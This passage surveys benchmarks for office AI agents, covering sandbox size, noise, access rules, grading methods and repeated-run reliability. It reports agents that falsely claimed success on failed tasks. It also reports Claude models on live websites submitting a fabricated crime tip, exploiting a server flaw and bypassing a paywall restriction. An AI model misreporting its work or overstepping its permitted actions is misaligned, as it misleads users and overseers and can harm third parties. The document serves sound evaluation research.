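Other benchmarks have larger or messier sandboxes, but they don't run the same tasks in a clean version. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated the workspaces of five employees of an internet company, with 20,476 files in all and 11,020 in the largest workspace. They used language models to generate each employee's folders, and deliberately included redundant folders, ambiguous names and archives. They filled the folders with public documents, spreadsheets and code, then generated emails and meeting notes that refer to these files. Some files have several versions, with names such as "report_v1", "report_reviewed" and "report_final".

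The 388 tasks don't name all the files that the agent needs. One task is to write a product strategy, for which the agent has to find nine files on markets, products, customers and logistics. On a 100-task subset, the best combination of model and harness passed about 60% of the criteria, compared with 80.7% for human experts who could use agents as assistants. Most agents did worst on tasks that involved tracing versions of a file or combining different types of file. Omitted content and faulty reasoning caused most failures, and formatting mistakes were rare.

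An agent can fail a Workspace-Bench task by writing a plausible report from an obsolete file. To detect this, Tang and colleagues recorded which files each task depends on, and a language model compares that list with the files the agent used. Agents were better at finding relevant files than at working out how the files were related, for example which spreadsheet a chart came from.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) simulates 47 applications in its sandbox. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, whose software connects other applications, and they based the tasks on what Zapier's customers try to automate, especially workflows that had drawn complaints. They then made the easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant data, wrong entries with names chosen to resemble the right ones, and company policies that override the obvious choice.

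In one task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap at 2pm on 20 February 2026. The agent has to look up the company's policy on which meeting takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary to the team chat. The policy is in a spreadsheet, but the agent should also check the inbox in case a later email overrides it.

When the benchmark came out in April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, completed 1.5%, yet it scored 97% on a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions and no noise. Because the tasks differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Two other tests are more informative. Even small models such as Haiku scored around 80–100% when they had hints about which functions to call and where to look, but not the actual values. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only from 9.6% to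 14.3% when it had just the tools each task required. The models could evidently operate the software but struggled to work out where the right information was and which rule applied.

Shepard and Salimans describe agents that assumed the data was in the CRM when it was in a spreadsheet, and gave up after a few general searches. Others processed only part of a list of 12 emails but reported that they had finished. Opus reported success in 72% of its failures and Gemini in 91%. In an office, these failures would go unnoticed until a customer complained.

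As with EnterpriseOps-Gym, the score doesn't estimate how much real work an agent can do, because Shepard and Salimans chose their techniques by finding what current models got wrong. It is better evidence of which kinds of noise make agents fail than of how often agents would encounter them.

Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) added access rules in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?* Their benchmark, EnterpriseBench, simulates a company with 4,500 emails, 3,000 chats and 30,195 CRM records, among other data. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a particular employee, and what the tools return depends on that employee's seniority and department. For example, everyone can read the internal social network, but only certain technical teams and their managers can open the code repositories. A language model drafted the rules and human experts checked them. About 5% of the tasks have no answer, and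 the agent should not invent one.

The best agent completed 41.8% of the tasks, compared with 70% for people. The agents used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, and current models would probably do much better. The access rules were always in force in the main experiments, which compare models and planning methods, so the scores don't show how much harder the rules make the work.

The tools in EnterpriseBench enforce the access rules, so an agent can't open a forbidden record by mistake. This tests whether the agent can cope with missing information, but not whether it shows discretion when the user may read a record but shouldn't share it. For example, if an HR manager asks for a summary of a department's year to send to the whole team, the agent will have access to everyone's sick leave and should leave it out. A benchmark for discretion would need to check what the agent's outgoing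 messages contain as well as the permissions on the data it reads.

| Sandbox | What it holds | Main source of noise | Access limits | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | 500 emails, 300 events, 200 customers, 300 project cards, 500 website visits | Searches that return five results | None | 98% of tasks |
| EnterpriseBench | 4,500 emails, 3,000 chats, 30,195 CRM records and seven other sources | Information scattered across sources | Seniority and department | 41.8% of tasks |
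| AutomationBench | Invented data in 47 simulated applications | Decoys and overriding policies | No logins | 9.9% of tasks |
| Workspace-Bench | 20,476 files in five workspaces | Old versions, ambiguous folders | One employee's files at a time | About 60% of criteria |
| WorkWorlds | Hundreds of files per employee | The rest of the company's records | Job and date | 79.5% of criteria |

### Whether size alone makes a test hard

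A defender of small sandboxes could reply that the number of records has little to do with difficulty. If the user wants the latest email from Kofi, a search by sender finds it as easily among 20,000 emails as among 500. And agents score poorly on EmailBench even though its mailbox has only 65 messages.

Results from the larger sandboxes partly support this reply. In Workspace-Bench, most agents did better in the researcher's workspace, which has 11,020 files, than in the product manager's, which has 1,379. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work, since the researcher's tasks involve more structured data and the product manager's are vaguer. Vishwakarma and colleagues examined 100 tasks attempted by an agent based on o1-mini, which failed 69. They attributed only 2 of the failures to incomplete or irrelevant search results, compared with 20 to breaking the task down badly and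 18 to choosing the wrong tool or application.

WorkWorlds deserves more weight than either comparison because the tasks were the same in both settings. The extra files lowered the scores by making the evidence harder to find. But Hua and Lian changed more than the number of files. They compared files chosen by someone who knew the answer with an unselected collection, and the selection itself gives the agent a strong hint about what is relevant. A sandbox with nine relevant files and 766 random ones might be almost as easy as one with only the nine, because the agent could dismiss the random files from their titles.

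The number of wrong records that a reasonable search returns is therefore a better guide to a task's difficulty than the total number of records. If the user asks for the approved third-quarter budget, the task is easy in an inbox of 20,000 emails where only one mentions that budget, but hard in an inbox of 500 where nine emails contain drafts of it and a tenth approves the sixth draft. Designers could publish this count for each task and add plausible wrong records until it matched the inboxes of people who do the job. Total size would then matter mainly for tasks that require the agent to go through everything, as in the calculation with 400 matches.

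By this measure, ordinary spam should do little harm to most WorkBench tasks, because a search for emails from Kofi won't return an advertisement. Spam matters more when the agent has to sort the inbox itself, for example to answer anything urgent, or when a fake message imitates a colleague. Adding spam, old threads and messages imitating colleagues to the WorkBench inbox, one type at a time, and rerunning the same 690 tasks would test this directly. In 2024, Styles and colleagues proposed adding more challenging data, but the 2026 rerun still used 500 emails. Only the controlled comparison in WorkWorlds measures how much extra records reduce performance, and it used company files.

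### Why builders copy systems instead of using live ones

Live office software already has the size, history and permissions that designers struggle to imitate. Styles and colleagues avoided it because it requires logins and its data changes. Anyone repeating a test would need the same account with the same contents. An agent that correctly cancels the next meeting with Nadia changes the calendar, so another agent given the same request would face a different task.

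Researchers can reset a sandbox to its starting state, but no office could do this with its real email while people were using it. After each Workspace-Bench task, a program compares the workspace with a saved copy, deletes new files, restores missing ones and replaces changed ones. Hua and Lian keep a digital fingerprint of every file in PharmaCo and check the rebuilt company against these fingerprints before each run.

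Live tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from October 2026 or earlier in which the company's Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and included a police form for tips. The model made up a sighting and submitted it. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

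In other cases, Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required payment. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Running office tests in a live system would risk unwanted changes in nearly every run, because the tasks involve sending messages and changing records. On WorkBench, GPT-4 made unwanted changes in 26% of tasks, or about 180 per run. Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 1.9% in 2026, which is still about 13 per run. In a live system, some of these errors would be emails to the wrong customer.

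Simulated applications lack some of the behaviour of real ones. Shepard and Salimans reproduced the structure of real applications' interfaces, including results spread over several pages, required fields and common error messages. They left out logins, so an agent never encounters an expired password or an account that lacks permission. Unless developers program it in, a simulated CRM also lacks the slowdown that a real one can have on the last day of the quarter.

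It is harder to make a sandbox's contents realistic than its functions. Real records preserve the odd history of a company, but they also contain private information. Hua and Lian could use real events because a company donated its records, but they don't release PharmaCo, the rewritten version. Other researchers can study the results and a fictional sample company, but can't rerun the main experiment. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead used public data that GPT-4o rephrased to fit an invented company. They can publish this data, but they acknowledge that synthetic data may make the tasks less realistic.

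A company testing an agent for its own use doesn't have to publish anything, so it can copy a few employees' mailboxes, calendars and customer records into a private sandbox, with their consent, and keep the spam, duplicates and existing permissions. Before the first run, it should disconnect outgoing email and check that the copy doesn't contain working links to live systems, such as a "confirm order" button in an old message.

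## Grading the result

Even a benchmark that copies an office faithfully needs a way to judge whether the agent did the work correctly. A program can compare the data after the run with the data a correct run would leave, or compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list. A person or a language model can also score the result against a rubric. Each method passes some runs that another would fail, so an agent's score depends partly on the method.

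### Comparing the final data

Suppose the user has five future meetings with Sam and writes "Cancel all future meetings with Sam". In WorkBench, the expected data is the calendar without those five rows and the other four databases unchanged. The agent passes if its final data matches this exactly and fails otherwise.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in ThinkingBox, a Microsoft benchmark with 507 tasks at five fictional companies, including an online shop, a hotel group and a car insurer. The grading program computes a hash of the final data, a short code that changes if any value changes, and compares it with the hash of the expected data. If they differ, it lists the rows and fields responsible.

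Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* shows with an example why the data matters more than the conversation. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. Someone who read only the conversation might pass this run.

Li and colleagues estimated how many failures a weaker grader would miss. Of 121,680 attempts by 12 models, 79,853 failed, and they checked these for signs of success. In 85% of the failed attempts, the agent ended normally with a closing message that contained no question. In 81%, it also used a tool that changes data, and in 67%, the last tool result also contained no error. A grader that relied on all these signs would have passed 53,697 failed attempts. Since only 41,827 attempts were correct, more than half of its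 passes would have been wrong.

### Comparing the tool calls

For the quiet-room request, a reference list might contain four calls: look up the booking, look up the customer's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket. Microsoft considers this kind of check brittle. An agent that opens the ticket first, skips the profile or repeats a lookup after a temporary error would fail, even if the final records were correct.

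Exact matching would also have marked GPT-4's run on WorkBench's "Front end" board as a failure, because GPT-4 first tried the wrong name, which added a call that isn't in the reference solution.

Matching can also be too lenient. If the grader compares only the names of the calls, an agent that makes all four in the right order but changes another guest's booking will pass.

Unlike the final data, tool calls show what the agent read. Opening a colleague's salary record while booking a meeting, for example, doesn't change that record. A grader therefore has to check the calls when a task forbids certain actions, as CRM-Agent-Bench does with its lists of prohibited tools and changes.

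### What the final data can't show

Final-state grading has trouble with tasks where the agent should change nothing, as well as with pure retrieval questions. Under WorkBench's rule, an agent that never changed anything would be graded as completing 18% of the tasks with no side effects. ThinkingBox avoided this by checking that an agent that does nothing fails every task.

Free text is hard to grade because there are many good ways to write the same email. WorkBench therefore specifies the subject and body of the emails it asks for, so the program can compare them character by character. In ten tasks, however, the request showed line breaks as a backslash followed by the letter n, while the answer key contained real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten.

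ThinkingBox uses a language model to grade the few points that depend on wording. In the quiet-room task, the program checks the booking and the ticket, and a judge model decides whether the reply says that the preference is subject to availability. Only 30 of the 507 tasks use a judge model. In the other 477, an agent that cancels the right booking but tells the customer the wrong refund amount can still pass. Li and colleagues accept this because using a judge on every task would make the results less consistent.

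Some requests also have several acceptable outcomes. If the user wants "half an hour with Kofi some time next week", there may be 40 suitable slots, and if the answer key lists only one, the other 39 would be marked wrong. WorkBench avoids this by specifying the earliest free time, and the ThinkingBox reviewers excluded tasks with more than one defensible resolution. Both choices keep the grading reliable, but they remove many of the requests that need judgement.

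A designer who wants to keep such requests can check conditions instead of the whole database. For the meeting with Kofi, the program could check that there is one new 30-minute event next week, that Kofi is on it, and that it doesn't clash with anything. However, the program will miss any damage the designer didn't think of, such as a deleted email, unless it also checks that nothing else has changed.

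### How partial work becomes a side effect

WorkBench counts a run as having a side effect if the agent changes any data and the final data doesn't match the answer key exactly. This is broader than the usual sense of the term, which is an unwanted change. If a user asks the agent to cancel all five meetings with Sam and it cancels only three, the run counts as having a side effect, even though the user wanted those three cancellations.

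| What the agent does | Task complete? | Side effect in WorkBench? | Changes the user didn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels all five meetings | Yes | No | 0 |
| Cancels three of the five | No | Yes | 0 |
| Cancels all five and a meeting with Kofi | No | Yes | 1 |
| Cancels nothing and reports a problem | No | No | 0 |
| Cancels nothing and reports that it cancelled all five | No | No | 0 |

GPT-4 sometimes made this kind of mistake in 2024 because calendar searches returned at most five events, so it cancelled only some of a long list of meetings. The user would have to cancel the rest, but wouldn't have to apologise to anyone. The false report in the last row doesn't count as a side effect, but it could cause more trouble because the user would think the meetings were cancelled.

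The broad rule complicates the comparison between old and new models. In Styles and Miller's results, Claude Fable 5 failed 2.3% of tasks and had side effects in 1.9%, so more than four in five of its failures changed something. For GPT-4 in 2024, the figures were 57% and 26%, so fewer than half did. Fable 5 does far less damage overall because it fails so rarely, but its results seem to contradict Styles and Miller's statement that the strongest agents now "fail almost entirely in harmless ways". Some of the changes may be half-finished work.

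A grader can separate these cases by comparing the agent's changes with the answer key one at a time. If the agent missed a change in the key, the work is incomplete, and if it made a change that isn't in the key, that change is a side effect. ThinkingBox records similar categories. Of the failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, 78% had a wrong value in some field, 43% had an extra record or effect, and 25% lacked a required one (a run can have more than one of these faults).

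### Faults in WorkBench's answer key

Final-state grading depends on an accurate answer key. When Styles and Miller revisited WorkBench in 2026, they found that it had marked some correct runs as failures.

The most widespread fault affected 56 tasks that ask for a chart from a given date onwards. The last day with data is 29 November 2023, and the sandbox's current date is 30 November. A chart ending on either day looks the same, but the answer key accepted only the 29th. Because WorkBench counts a wrong chart as a side effect, this probably also inflated GPT-4's side-effect rate in 2024. The corrected grader accepts both dates.

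In another task, the user wanted to push back their first meeting by two hours. The expected data had the meeting ending at 6:30pm, although the agent's instructions say no meeting may end after 6pm. An agent that followed the rule and refused got no credit. Styles and Miller shortened the delay so the meeting ends by 6pm.

In total, they changed the wording or the correct answer of 56 tasks, or 8% of the benchmark. These can't be the same as the 56 chart tasks, because they include the corrections to emails and meetings. Counting every fix that could change whether a correct run passes, such as ignoring the order of the results, brings the total to 90 to 95 tasks, or about 14%.

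They scored the same GPT-4 on both versions to measure the effect, and its completion rate rose from 49% to 57%. They attribute the whole gain to a fairer benchmark. Eight points is about 55 tasks, and at most 95 tasks changed, so GPT-4 would have to have gained on more than half of the changed tasks to account for the whole rise. The new version also has clearer tool descriptions, which the agent receives on every task, and these may have helped too.

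The 57% figure is a better starting point for judging progress than GPT-4's first result of 43%. About 14 of the 55 points between that first result and Fable 5's 98% came from changes to the harness and the benchmark (6 from retries after formatting mistakes and 8 from the corrections). The other 41 came from better models and from the newer tool-calling interface that Styles and Miller used for all of those models.

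### EmailBench: a program and a judge

*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, September 2026), built at Microsoft, grades results with both checks on the data and a rubric. Its 206 tasks all take place in the mailbox of one research executive at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox has 65 synthetic messages that draw on themes in Enron's published emails, along with 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. The agent has 46 tools and up to 15 steps.

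A program runs 258 fixed checks, which Singh and colleagues call static assertions. Nearly half look for particular text in the agent's answer, and most of the others test the data, for example whether a folder exists. A language model also judges the run against a rubric written for the task. It receives the request, the answer and a shortened record of the tool calls, and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the result partly satisfies the rubric. The judge alone grades the 43 tasks that have no fixed checks.

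For the other 163 tasks, the score s gives equal weight to the two parts:

s = ½ × (score on the fixed checks) + ½ × (judge's score)

The run passes if s is at least 0.5 and it passes every critical check. A critical rubric needs a judge's score of only 0.5 to pass.

| Fixed checks | Judge | s | Critical checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | The rubric is not critical, and all the fixed checks pass | Pass |
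| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | The rubric is critical | Fail |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | The fixed checks are not critical | Pass |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | The rubric is critical | Pass |

A run can therefore pass even if the judge gives it a score of zero, meaning that it completely fails the rubric. One run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly did. The user asked the agent to create three folders, then move automated messages into one, important messages into another and the remaining unread messages into the third, in that order. The agent made 29 tool calls, created the three folders twice, and ran out of steps while still listing messages. In its final answer, it said it would continue. It passed all six fixed checks, which counted the moved messages but not where they went, so its score was 0.5. It failed only because the rubric for that task was critical.

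All three tasks that Singh and colleagues describe in full have critical rubrics, so it is unclear how many runs passed despite a zero from the judge. Nobody compared the judge's scores with those of human experts, whereas Hua and Lian did so for WorkWorlds. The judge runs on the same model as the agent labelled GPT-5, so it might have favoured that agent, although the agent finished last of the eight.

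### Why 99.7% of calls succeeded and 33.5% of tasks passed

Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 69 of the 206 tasks (33.5%). The other seven agents, including GPT-5.5, passed between 20.9% and 29.6%. Newer models would probably do better, but these results still show a gap between operating the software and finishing the work. Of Sonnet's 1,170 tool calls, 99.7% ran without an error. A call that runs without an error can still retrieve the wrong messages, move too few of them, or be one step of a job the agent never finishes.

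Pass rates also fell as more applications were involved.

| Applications in the task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 53 | 34.0% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 24 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 7 | 14.3% | 0% |

The last row has only seven tasks, so Sonnet's 14.3% is a single pass. The tasks in each row also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding an application. The difficulty labels are even less informative, since Sonnet passed 42.1% of tasks labelled intermediate and only 11.8% of those labelled basic.

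One reason is that some of the tasks were impossible, or nearly so. Singh and colleagues screened the benchmark after the runs and flagged 54 tasks. Of these, 19 involve an application that the agents had no tools for, such as project boards. In 30, the request comes from another user, but the agent still gets the Enron executive's mailbox. Another 6 need a company directory or contact groups, which the agents couldn't reach. One task is counted twice because it has two of these problems.

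Removing the flagged tasks unexpectedly lowered the score. Sonnet passed 28.3% of the 152 remaining tasks and 48.1% of the flagged ones, and the other seven agents showed the same pattern. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the mix of tasks. The judge alone decides 42.6% of the flagged tasks, compared with 13.2% of the rest, and only one flagged task has the basic label, compared with 16 of the others. Singh and colleagues don't treat the remaining 152 tasks as a clean version of the benchmark.

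Their explanation suggests that the judge may be easier to satisfy than the fixed checks, since an answer that partly satisfies a rubric passes when there are no other checks. Some passes are hard to believe. The agent labelled o3 passed two of the ten project-board tasks, although it had no tool for reading or changing a board.

Other faults push scores down. One task asks what percentage of each person's emails are unread, and a critical check requires a percentage in the answer. The designers wrote the check as a search pattern, but the program looks for the pattern's own symbols as ordinary text, which no normal answer contains. Sonnet's answer included "100.0%" and failed the check. (The judge also found its analysis wrong, so it would have failed anyway.)

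A rounding error in the calendar gives four events a length of zero, so a correct search for free time can disagree with the rubric. The email tools also keep returning the original mailbox after the agent has moved messages, so an agent that checks its work, as a careful employee would, sees the messages in their old places. This may help explain why Sonnet kept listing messages in the folder task until it ran out of steps.

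A low score can therefore come from the test as well as from the agent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the agent, the environment and the grading together. Four of their agents failed the same 117 tasks, and 45% of these are calendar tasks, compared with 35% of the whole benchmark. These tasks are a good place to start looking for faults in the test, because a task that all four agents fail is either hard or broken. A person who tried each one with the same 46 tools would often find out which.

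### Solving a task once or every time

All the results so far come from a single score per task, but an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Three measures describe what happens over repeated runs. Let θ be the probability that the agent solves a particular task in one attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent.

- **pass@1** is the average of θ over all tasks. It estimates how often one attempt succeeds.
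- **pass@k** is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^k. It estimates how often at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the average of θ^k. It estimates how often all k attempts succeed.

Take a benchmark with two tasks, one that the agent always solves and one that it solves 40% of the time.

| | Always solved | Solved 40% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
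| pass@3 | 1.00 | 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 | 0.89 |
| pass^3 | 1.00 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.53 |

The correct way to calculate pass^3 is to cube the agent's pass rate on each task and then average the results. Cubing the overall score instead (0.70³ = 0.34) would be right only if the agent had a 70% chance of passing each task. Here the agent never fails one of the two tasks, so pass^k can't fall below 0.5 however large k is. An average score isn't enough to work out pass^k because it doesn't show how the failures are spread across tasks.

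Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. Its wording varies from run to run, so the results also reflect how well the agent handles different phrasing.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 runs | Solved in all 20 runs | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 tasks (79.1%) | 241 tasks (47.5%) | 106 tasks |
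| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 tasks (91.1%) | 128 tasks (25.2%) | 45 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 tasks (71.0%) | 231 tasks (45.6%) | 147 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 tasks (93.9%) | 68 tasks (13.4%) | 31 tasks |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level on pass@1, but Opus passed every trial on nearly twice as many tasks. It either passed every trial or failed every trial on 347 of the 507 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4. A company could test Opus several times on each kind of request, give it the kinds it handles and keep the rest for people. With GPT-5.4, one successful trial would be a much weaker predictor of the next attempt. GPT-6 Astra rises from fifth place to second on the same measure.

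The table gives the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, which is the most direct estimate of pass^20. Li and colleagues also report a smoother estimate that gives partial credit. A task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95²⁰, or 0.36 of a success, so this estimate tends to be too high. For GPT-5.4 it is 30.6%, compared with 25.2% in the table.

The high figures for solving a task at least once in several attempts are less useful for office work. They apply only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and every attempt starts afresh. In a real office, the second attempt starts with whatever the first one left, including emails that can't be unsent.

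Some ThinkingBox failures also have causes other than the agent. In a sample of the simulated user's replies, two judge models flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as unsuccessful runs. The version of ThinkingBox in OpenEnv, a collection of environments for testing and training agents, reports these errors separately.

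That choice matters more for pass^20 than for pass@1. If 0.5% of runs hit a system error, pass@1 falls by at most half a point. But an agent that would otherwise solve a task every time has a 9.5% chance of at least one error in 20 runs (1 − 0.995²⁰), and a single error removes the task from the pass^20 count.

Singh and colleagues ran each EmailBench task once per agent, and the WorkBench results also come from one run per task. Fable 5's 97.7% on WorkBench could therefore reflect very different levels of reliability. If it always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, its pass^20 is also 97.7%. If it has a 97.7% chance on every task, its pass^20 is 0.977²⁰, or 63%. A company that wants an agent to send the same report every Friday would need repeated runs to know which case is closer to the truth.

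## From single requests to conversations and working days

Repeated runs measure how reliably an agent carries out the same request, but every request in WorkBench is single-turn. Real requests are often incomplete, and the sender may change their mind or need a colleague's agreement.

### What a single-turn request leaves out

In one WorkBench request, the agent must give Santiago the overdue tasks that Fatima hasn't started, and the only correct outcome is to reassign her database query card.

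A manager might instead write, "Fatima is swamped, can you move some of her work?" The agent would have to ask which work to move and who should take it. Suppose the manager replies that Santiago should get whatever is overdue and not started. The agent finds the query card, but people often forget to move a card when they begin a task, so it checks with Fatima and Santiago before changing anything. The correct outcome depends on their replies.

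| What the agent hears | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Fatima hasn't started, and Santiago has time | Give the card to Santiago |
| Fatima started yesterday and forgot to move the card | Leave the card with her and tell the manager |
| Santiago is away until Monday | Ask the manager who else could take it |
| The manager writes again to say the deadline is now next week | Leave the card with Fatima and change its due date |
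| Fatima hasn't answered by the end of the day | Change nothing yet and tell the manager why |

WorkBench calculates its answer key from the starting data alone. In a conversational version, the answer key would also depend on the replies, and three replies with two possible versions each allow up to eight outcomes. Designers can keep this manageable by deciding in advance what each simulated person knows and wants, so that only one outcome is correct however the conversation goes.

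The order of actions also starts to matter. An agent might give Santiago the card, then move it back when Fatima says she has already started. The final data would be correct, but Santiago would have seen the card and might have begun the work. A grader that compares only the final data would miss this.

Single-turn tests also leave out waiting and interruptions. If a reassignment needs approval from Santiago's own manager, the agent should ask, work on something else, and return to the board when the answer comes. In WorkBench, the agent never has a reason to put a task aside. It also doesn't have to notice that work needs doing and turn it into a request, which is a large part of many office jobs.

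### How many benchmarks include other people

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the person doing a task already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from having to get these things from other people. In the paper's example, an HR employee must work out staff members' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the right date could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and a benefits administrator. Some of these sources may conflict, and some of the information may be confidential.

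They then checked how often 522 prominent benchmarks include such conditions. The sample came from two public indexes, conference papers that won awards or prominent slots, and the results that AI labs report for their main models. Claude Opus 5.5 read each benchmark's paper and looked for six features, including scattered information, limits on authority, and conditions that change during the task. It had to support each feature it found with a quotation.

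Of the 522 papers, 60% mentioned at least one feature, but only 23% (118) built one into the test, and 16% (81) reported separate results for one. Only four benchmarks required information that colleagues held, and only two, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer, made the agent's task depend on the work of colleagues in an organization.

The 23% figure is a poor guide to office benchmarks because the sample covers the whole field, including math tests that have no reason to involve colleagues. Among 523 conference papers that looked organizational or used games, 77% built in at least one feature. The model also read only the papers, not the tests, so it would have missed anything the papers didn't describe. Victor Barres, the first author, has an interest in the result, since he also led two benchmarks that fill the gap, tau2-bench and CoworkerBench. Still, classification errors alone can't easily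 explain the near-absence of colleagues.

### A user who answers questions

The smallest step up from WorkBench is to add a simulated user, usually a language model with a written description of what the person wants. In *tau2-bench* (2025), a customer service benchmark, the user can also act. For example, the agent may be able to change a phone customer's account, but only the customer can change the settings on the phone. The agent has to explain what to do, find out what happened and adjust its advice. Barres and colleagues report that agents succeeded substantially less often in this setup than in a version where they did everything themselves. The two versions pose the same technical problem, so the drop reflects the difficulty of working through another person.

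CRMArena-Pro made a similar comparison for customer records in 2025. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the whole request came in one message, and about 35% when a simulated user revealed the details over several messages. An agent that didn't ask for a missing detail could not make up for it by searching the CRM.

Those figures are now out of date. Agents talking to simulated customers in 2026 averaged 82.1% on CRM-Agent-Bench's tasks without prohibitions, and the best agent on ThinkingBox succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. The tasks differ, so these scores can't be used to measure how much of the 23-point gap remains, but strong agents no longer fail most attempts just because a task involves a conversation.

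### Colleagues who hold part of the answer

An office agent also has to deal with people who didn't make the request. TheAgentCompany, released in 2024, simulates a software company with internal websites, code repositories and a chat system. The agent works as an employee and can message colleagues, each played by a language model. Many of them have information the agent needs, but some tasks require persuasion. In one, the agent has to negotiate down a colleague's request that exceeds the budget.

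The best agent in 2025 completed about 30% of the 175 tasks, and newer models would probably do much better. Each task still begins with a written assignment. The sandbox also resets between tasks, as Hua and Lian point out, so a promise to a colleague in one task has no consequences in the next.

TheAgentCompany's score combines the difficulty of getting information from colleagues with the difficulty of the work itself. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) separates the two for programming. It has 101 assignments in simulated engineering organizations, each with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handover note and has to gather the remaining requirements from colleagues and company records. In a second version, it receives all the requirements at the start.

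For the two models named in this comparison, the complete requirements raised the pass rate on software tests by about 16 percentage points but did not raise the share of assignments finished entirely. However, the leading models finished fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments, so a modest improvement in the share finished would be hard to detect.

The agents usually asked the right colleague first. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often failed to ask again. In the Fatima example, such an agent would send her a sensible question at 10am and never look for the reply.

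### Events that arrive while the agent works

*Gaia2* (2026) adds events that happen during a task, and some of its tasks have deadlines. For instance, a user might ask the agent to book a room if a colleague hasn't answered within five minutes. The simulated clock keeps running while the model produces text, so a slow model can act too late even if it makes the right decision.

This is realistic, but it makes the score depend on the speed of the computers running the agent as well as on the agent's judgement. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) note in *CoworkerBench* that one model's score on Gaia2's time-sensitive tasks rose from 0% to 34.4% when the clock ignored the time the model spent generating text. A company choosing a system for live customer calls should want the score to include that delay, but someone comparing how well two models handle deadlines should want it left out, because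 a busy server could change the ranking.

Interruptions can also come from the agent's other work. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test of three agent systems with growing numbers of simultaneous tasks. The completion rate fell from 16.7% with 12 tasks to 8.7% with 46. If these are shares of each list, the agents finished about four tasks instead of two with the longer list, but left 42 unfinished instead of 10. In an office, somebody may be waiting for each unfinished task.

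### Work nobody has assigned

*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark built at Microsoft to test whether an agent can read a manager's inbox and notice, for example, that a report is due on Friday. The benchmark simulates six months at a company and gives the agent one employee's mail, chat, calendar, files and business records on a particular date. The agent must first list the employee's outstanding tasks. Most of the records contain none, because they are background material, requests to somebody else or requests the employee has already answered.

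A program matches each item on the list to a real task by checking whether the agent cited the right request as evidence. The agent then carries out each matched task in a fresh session, and the program grades what changed in the workspace. Chen and colleagues can therefore tell whether an agent failed a task by overlooking it or by doing it badly.

In an illustrative task, an engineer has to recommend one of three finished training runs for an AI model. Run B has the best result, but it used more data than the others, and the lab allows comparisons only between runs on the same data. To succeed, the agent has to find the request, the results and the rule, then email the lead recommending Run A.

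The main test has 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. The table shows four of the 17 models that attempted it. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and includes partial credit, so it isn't a completion rate.

| Model | Real tasks found | Precision of the list | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | 90.5% | 0.698 |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.1% | 60.5% | 0.635 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 90.4% | 0.541 |
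| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.3% | 32.1% | 0.234 |

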